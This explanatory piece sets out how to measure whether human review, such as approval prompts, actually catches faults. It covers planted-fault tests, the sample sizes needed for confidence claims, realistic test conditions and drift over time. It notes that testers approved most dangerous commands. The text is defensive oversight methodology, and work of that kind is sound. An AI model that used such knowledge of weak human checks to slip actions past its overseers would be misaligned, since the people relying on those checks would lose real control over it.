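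An organisation needs to measure how many faults a human check catches before counting it in a safety argument, which is a reasoned case that a system is safe enough to use. Signed forms and approval clicks show only that someone completed a step. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. A company that assumed its approval prompts would stop 90% of such commands would expect 10% to get through, but at the testers' refusal rate about 86% would.

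An organisation can measure how reliably reviewers catch faults by planting some. Reviewers would have to catch 29 planted faults in a row to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of faults. If they missed one, they would need to catch 45 out of 46. A claim of at least 99% would take 299 in a row. The planted faults also have to be spread across the staff, because one careful person's record is weak evidence about her colleagues. The organisation should also count how often reviewers reject harmless cases, since someone who rejects everything will catch every fault.

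The test has to reflect working conditions, including the usual workload, interruptions and shift length. The planted faults should resemble those the automation misses. They should also be rare, even though this makes the test longer, because the prevalence effect could otherwise inflate the catch rate.

A good result doesn't stay valid indefinitely, because people can lose skill or become less careful, and software updates can change the faults they face. An organisation comparing two periods would need about 80 planted faults in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, and about 290 in each to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 70%.

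Many organisations won't have that many cases, and some can't plant faults safely, but they can still use a lower figure that their evidence supports. For example, ten planted faults caught in a row support a catch rate of about 74%. An organisation with no measurements should enter zero for the human check and ask whether the system would be safe enough with nobody checking it.
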